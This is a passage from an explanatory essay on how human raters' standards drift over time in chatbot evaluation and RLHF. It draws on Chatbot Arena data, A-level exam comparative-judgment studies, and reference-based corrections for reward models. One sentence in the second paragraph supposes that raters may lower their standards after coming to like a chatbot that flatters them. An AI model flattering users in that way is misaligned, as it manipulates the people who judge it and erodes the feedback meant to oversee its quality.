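Arena's overall figures resemble the case in which the output and the standard rise together and the developer misses the progress. When only the standard rises, the developer gets a false alarm. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 unchanged models with enough votes, and for 17 of them, rejections rose significantly on the pairs that included the model. A platform that tracked each model's acceptance separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had deteriorated.

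A falling standard is more dangerous because outputs can get worse without setting off the alarm. Arena's voters became stricter, but standards do sometimes fall. Chen and colleagues cite *Reputation inflation* (2022), a study of an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. Raters' standards could also fall if they spend months reading mediocre answers or come to like a chatbot that flatters them.

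How much this matters depends on how fast the quality falls. After the bad update at the start of this example, which lowered A's value to −1.5, the rater would accept A 7% of the time if her standard stayed at 0. She would accept it 18% of the time if her standard had fallen by 0.6, and 2% of the time if it had risen by 0.6. All three rates are far enough below 69% for the developer to notice. A sudden collapse leaves raters little time to adjust, so even a drifting score should reveal it, but during a decline over several years their standard can fall along with the outputs.

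## Can fixed references give comparisons back their level?

When a rater's standard falls along with the outputs, she may not notice the decline. Saved outputs from the first year can reveal both changes because their quality stays the same. Developers can use such fixed references in several ways, and each requires a different assumption about the rater.

### Subtracting the drift

The simplest way to recover the level is to measure how much harsher raters have become towards unchanged outputs, then subtract that change from their verdicts on everything else. Zhang and colleagues did this with only one repeated research idea per person, which made the estimate very noisy. Chatbot Arena had far more references, because many unchanged models stayed on the site for months.

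Chen and colleagues tested the correction on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly changes in the share of "both are bad" votes using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those changes from the share for the model's own pairs. The correction reduced the average rise in the share from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Three models still had a statistically significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

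A developer can use this correction without knowing why the verdicts changed. If voters had started to ask harder questions, for example, the other pairs would have shown the effect too. The correction only requires that the cause affected the references and the corrected model equally. This was roughly true on Arena, where rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest. But a newly released model has no trend to check, so the test can't show that the correction works equally well for the latest systems.

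Across Arena as a whole, voters rejected both answers 20.6% of the time in August 2024, but their verdicts on unchanged pairs had become 17.8 points harsher since May 2023. Subtracting that shift leaves about 3%, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. This estimate is rough, because the same subtraction would give a negative share for a strong pair that voters rejected 10% of the time.

Converting the percentages to a quality scale first is safer. In the earlier worked example, a rise of 0.6 in the rater's standard cut her acceptance of the unchanged output A from 69% to 46%, and she accepted the new output C 69% of the time. Adding A's lost 23 points to C's rate gives an estimate of 92% under her old standard. In standard deviations, A's score fell from 0.5 to −0.1, and C's 69% corresponds to 0.5. Adding back the lost 0.6 gives C its true value of 1.1, which corresponds to an acceptance rate of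 86%.

Arena's references were models rather than saved answers, so voters judged their responses to new prompts every month. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, because the task would stay the same too.

### Judging old and new work side by side

A developer can ask today's raters to compare old outputs with new ones instead of correcting verdicts from different years. Education researchers have used this approach to test whether good exam grades have become easier to get. In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues (2016) studied A-levels, the exams that many school leavers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take before university.

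They obtained 66 candidates' exam papers from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, graded A, B or E (the lowest pass). There were six papers for each grade in each year, except that they could get no B papers from 1996. A researcher retyped the questions and copied out the answers by hand, so that old typefaces and handwriting would not give away the date. The team then split the papers into 546 answers to single questions.

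The judges were 20 doctoral students in mathematics, who first passed a test on the same kinds of questions. They came from various countries, and none guessed what the study was about. In an earlier study of this kind, the judges had worked out the purpose, so a belief that exams used to be harder could have influenced them. Each judge compared 250 pairs of answers, deciding each time which candidate was the better mathematician, for a total of 5,000 judgments. Jones and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments and averaged the strengths of each candidate's answers.

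On average, each step up in grade added 0.389 on the resulting scale, and each later year subtracted 0.025 for the same grade. Over the 48 years from 1964 to 2012, the yearly drop adds up to 1.2, or about three grades. A candidate with a modern B had performed roughly as well as one with an E in the 1960s.

The whole decline seems to have happened between 1968 and 1996. Candidates in 2012 were slightly ahead of those with the same grades in 1996, by 0.289, but the 95% interval runs from −0.540 to 1.118, or from 1.4 grades worse to 2.9 grades better. The study found no evidence of a decline since the 1990s, but with so few papers it could easily have missed one.

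The comparisons alone would have shown only that the 1960s candidates were better than modern ones with the same grade. We can also say something about the level, because examiners in the 1960s had decided that E-grade work was just good enough to pass. A stored chatbot answer could serve the same purpose if raters recorded at the time whether it was acceptable.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their judges could only apply the values of present-day mathematicians. Examiners in 1964 might have ranked the same answers differently. In an older study, examiners marked papers from 1963 and 1973 against the 1973 criteria, and had to ignore some of what the 1963 candidates had achieved because it no longer fitted the syllabus. Asking for an overall judgment avoids that problem, but the judgment still depends on who makes it and when.

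### Allowing for harder questions

Candidates in different years also answered different questions. Someone who completely answers an easy question can look like a better mathematician than someone who gets halfway through a hard one. If the 1960s questions had been easier, this could have produced the apparent decline.

To check, Jones and colleagues wrote an answer worth full marks to every question, as a "perfect candidate" would, and 18 of the judges made 810 comparisons between these answers. Since every answer was complete, the answers to harder questions should have looked more impressive. The 1960s answers were still judged better than the modern ones, which suggests that the 1960s questions were harder. The results for individual questions had a correlation of 0.68 with those of the main study. If the judges made too little allowance for the harder questions, they were too severe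 on the 1960s candidates, and the real decline may have been larger than three grades.

Judges seem to make too little allowance for an exam's difficulty. This is known as the Good and Cresswell effect, after two researchers who studied exams with an easier and a harder version in 1988. Their examiners gave lower grades than statistics predicted on the harder version and higher grades than predicted on the easier one. But the examiners were making absolute judgments of what grade a paper deserved, and the statistical predictions may have been wrong. A later study that used comparisons between such versions did not find the effect.

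*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (Curcin and Lee, 2025) used a better benchmark, the National Reference Test. The test belongs to Ofqual, England's exam regulator, where Curcin and Lee work. Each pupil takes one of eight booklets in English or mathematics, and every question appears in two booklets. With this overlap and answers from more than 26,000 pupils in each subject, statisticians can work out precisely how the booklets differ in difficulty.

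For their own test, Curcin and Lee chose pairs of booklets with no questions in common. In 17 exercises, experienced examiners first considered which booklet was harder, then judged which of two pupils had done better overall, taking the difficulty into account. The examiners did not see the pupils' marks. Curcin and Lee used these judgements to estimate how many marks on one booklet were equivalent to a given mark on the other.

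Suppose that when two pupils have equal marks, examiners prefer the one who took booklet A to the one who took booklet B 60% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.4. If each extra mark for the booklet B pupil lowers the log-odds by 0.2, that pupil needs two more marks for an even chance of being preferred, so booklet A is two marks harder.

In English, these estimates differed from the statistical ones by less than 1 mark out of 25 on average. In mathematics they were off by about 1 mark out of 50 when each pupil's work appeared in many comparisons, and by nearly 2 when it appeared in only one. When different examiners repeated an exercise, the two results typically differed by about a mark.

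The examiners could easily appear accurate on this test. The English booklets were equally difficult, so the examiners had nothing to correct for. The mathematics booklets differed by about two marks at most, so someone who assumed they were equally hard would also have been close.

The test of bias is more informative, although it rests on only a few cases. Curcin and Lee looked at the grade boundaries where the two mathematics booklets differed by more than 1.5 marks. When the new booklet was easier, every version of the method wrongly treated it as harder, so pupils who took it would have got better grades than they deserved. When the new booklet was harder, one method allowed for this correctly and the other allowed for it too little.

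A developer who compares 2023 answers to 2023 prompts with 2026 answers to 2026 prompts runs the same risk. If users ask harder questions as chatbots improve, raters may underestimate the newer system. Examiners can't solve this problem by making a candidate from 1964 sit the 2012 exam, but developers can give the 2026 system the 2023 prompts. If the 2023 model still exists, they can also give it the 2026 prompts.

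### Finding a zero point

So far, the level has come from an earlier verdict on the reference. Researchers have also looked for a zero point in the comparisons themselves. Late in his career, Thurstone reported that his laboratory had found the zero point of a utility scale by experiment and had shown that subjective values are additive. In a 1957 paper, he and the psychologist Lyle Jones called this point the rational origin.

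If values add up, comparisons that include bundles of items can locate zero. Suppose comparisons between possible gifts put a pen at 1, a lamp at 2, and the pen and lamp together at 5, on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If the true zero is at *c* on this scale, the true values are 1 − *c*, 2 − *c* and 5 − *c*. The bundle should be worth the sum of its parts:

(1 − *c*) + (2 − *c*) = 5 − *c*

so *c* is −2. The pen is really worth 3, the lamp 4 and the two together 7. An unwanted gift would have a negative value, because people would rather have the lamp alone than the lamp with an ugly vase.

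With several bundles, a researcher can check whether they all imply the same zero point. One way is to compare two nested models, where one is a special case of the other. The simpler model makes each bundle's value the sum of its parts' values, and the fuller one lets each bundle have its own value. If the fuller model fits much better, the values aren't additive and the zero point can't be trusted. Böckenholt's three methods in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* also compare nested models to look for the zero point.

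Chatbot answers don't add up like gifts, since two copies of a good answer are worth no more than one. But a rater can compare an answer with having no answer at all. Rho and Lee build their reward model on this idea by letting the rater reject every answer she sees. They set the reward for rejection at zero, so the reward for an answer is

*R* = ln(share of times the rater chooses the answer) − ln(share of times she rejects them all)

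A positive reward means the answer is good enough for that prompt. The table shows an example with two answers, before and after the rater's standard rises by 0.6.

| | First answer | Second answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices, before | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Reward, before | 0.51 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Share of choices, after | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Reward, after | −0.09 | −1.01 | 0 |

The rater still chooses the first answer two and a half times as often as the second, so the comparison hasn't changed, but the first answer has gone from acceptable to unacceptable. Letting raters reject every answer gives the scale a zero, but that zero is the rater's threshold, so it moves when the rater's standards do. Rho and Lee also assume that the threshold differs between prompts, because people tolerate small errors in a story more than in a factual answer.

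Data preparation can also easily shift the zero point. Discarding half of the "neither" verdicts to balance the dataset would add ln 2, or 0.69, to both rewards in the first row of the table. The second answer would then rise from −0.41 to 0.28 and seem acceptable. Rho and Lee therefore warn against rebalancing and recommend treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model itself needs work.

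### Fitting scores and comparisons to one scale

A developer who has both scores and comparisons can fit a single model to all of them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that formalises the view that every score is a hidden comparison, by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. A comparison depends on the difference between two outputs' values, *θ*₁ − *θ*₂. A rating depends on *θ*₁ − *θ*₀, where *θ*₀ is the neutral point between a favourable and an unfavourable rating. The model estimates *θ*₀ from the data along with its other parameters.

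The model has a single neutral point for all ratings, but a developer could extend it by giving each year its own. In the worked example, the rater accepted A 69% of the time in the first year and C 69% of the time in the second. If C also beats A in 66% of direct comparisons, it must be 0.6 better, so the standard must have risen by 0.6. The rater doesn't have to accept or reject A again for this to work. Without comparisons that link the two years, or repeated verdicts on A, a better output and a more lenient rater would look the same in the data.

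Fageot and colleagues tested their model only on simulated data with a constant neutral point. When ratings and comparisons cost the same, the choice between them made little difference. Mixing them helped when comparisons were more expensive and the best items mattered most. In one simulation, a comparison cost as much as eight ratings, and the model used the ratings to choose which items to compare. The correlation between estimated and true values, weighted toward the best items, was about 0.6 with only one kind of judgment and over 0.9 with a mixture, even if only a tenth of the budget went to one of the two formats. This is a reason to collect some of each, although real raters are less orderly than simulated ones.

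Researchers who study image and video quality already combine the two formats. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, developed a statistical method for merging rating and comparison experiments, including existing datasets. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) links average ratings to the scale from comparisons by a straight line:

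quality = *a* × average rating + *b*

More complicated curves were also tried, but the straight line described image ratings well. Under pure recalibration, a developer could estimate a separate *b* for each period, and also a separate *a* if raters had begun to use a narrower part of the scale. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025) adapts this kind of method to the Bradley–Terry model for compressed videos, with units chosen so that a video one point better than another beats it 75% of the time.

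*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) describes a procedure that takes less work for light fields, which are images that also record the direction of the light. Viewers first rate each image from 0 to −3 against a reference, then directly compare only the images whose ratings are too close to rank them. The reference enters the final calculation as one more item, which anchors the scale. Chatbot answers rarely have a natural reference like the original that a compressed image ought to match, and answers to requests for advice have none.

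For chatbots, the simplest approach may be to ask raters for both a choice and a judgment of acceptability every time, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Judging each answer separately would also show whether the answer not chosen was acceptable.

### Where references fail

A reference that every new output beats no longer measures anything, so developers also need stored outputs from the years in between. Suppose the newest output is 6 units above the oldest on the worked example's scale, with a stored output at every unit in between. If raters make 100 comparisons per step, adding up the six steps estimates the full gap with a standard error of about 0.5. But if raters judged each step in a different year, the total may mix several sets of priorities, so it is safer to have today's raters judge the whole chain again.

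References for acceptance also become less useful as the rater's standard rises. Once her standard has risen to 3, she accepts the old output A only 0.6% of the time, so a further rise to 4 would be almost impossible to detect. Developers therefore need to introduce newer references while raters still accept the old ones fairly often, and have raters judge both for a while.

Reweighting is harder to correct for. In the earlier example of changing weights, the value of an accurate but plain answer fell from 1.2 to 0.8, while that of a stylish but less accurate one rose from 0.8 to 1.2. A developer whose only reference was the plain answer would conclude that the rater had become 0.4 stricter. Adding 0.4 to the stylish answer's value would put it at 1.6, twice the original, although neither answer had changed.

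With both answers as references, the developer would see one fall and the other rise, and would know that something other than strictness had changed. The developer can therefore use a varied set of references to detect reweighting, but not to determine which priorities are right. Similar reweighting may explain why four of the 18 Arena models kept a significant trend after the correction, when chance alone would usually produce about one. Changes in how companies ran the models could also have contributed.

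Scores can also shift with the mix of samples even when the anchors stay the same, as in the listening test that Cooper and Yamagishi cite. Raters should therefore judge the references mixed in with the new outputs in the same sessions. As with anchoring vignettes, the correction fails if raters recognise the references and treat them differently.

### Applying this to RLHF

To use fixed references in RLHF, a developer would have to save prompts and outputs from early checkpoints, which are versions of a model stored during training. The saved outputs should vary in quality and style, for the reasons above. Raters would judge some of them again in every new round of data collection, without knowing which outputs were old. For each pair, they would choose the better output and say whether each was acceptable.

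This need not take many judgments. In the worked example, 400 acceptance verdicts on A in each year would measure the change in the rater's standard with a standard error of about 0.09, easily enough to detect a rise of 0.6. That assumes the verdicts are independent, which is optimistic. For the main Arena trend, the standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.18 when Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affected all the votes in a given week. Spreading the references over many weeks would therefore be better than judging them all at once.

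The developer could then train the reward model on both kinds of verdict. The choices would enter through the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. The acceptance verdicts would enter through a similar one:

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r* − *θ*ₜ))

where *r* is the output's reward and *θ*ₜ is the raters' standard in period *t*. Setting the standard for one period to zero gives the reward model an origin, and the references show how far the standard has moved in every other period. Old acceptance labels could then stay in the training data without teaching the model two different thresholds.

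Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did part of this when they kept repeating one type of comparison to check for labeler drift. Their check could have caught a change in which summaries labelers preferred, but not a general increase in strictness, because that would have cancelled out when labelers compared two summaries. Asking labelers whether the repeated summaries were good enough would have covered both.

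The developer must also decide which period's standard to use. Chen and colleagues argue that platforms should report acceptance by both a fixed standard and the current one, because users' needs may really have grown. For training, returning to an earlier standard makes sense if raters have only recalibrated, but not if they have learned to spot faults they used to miss.
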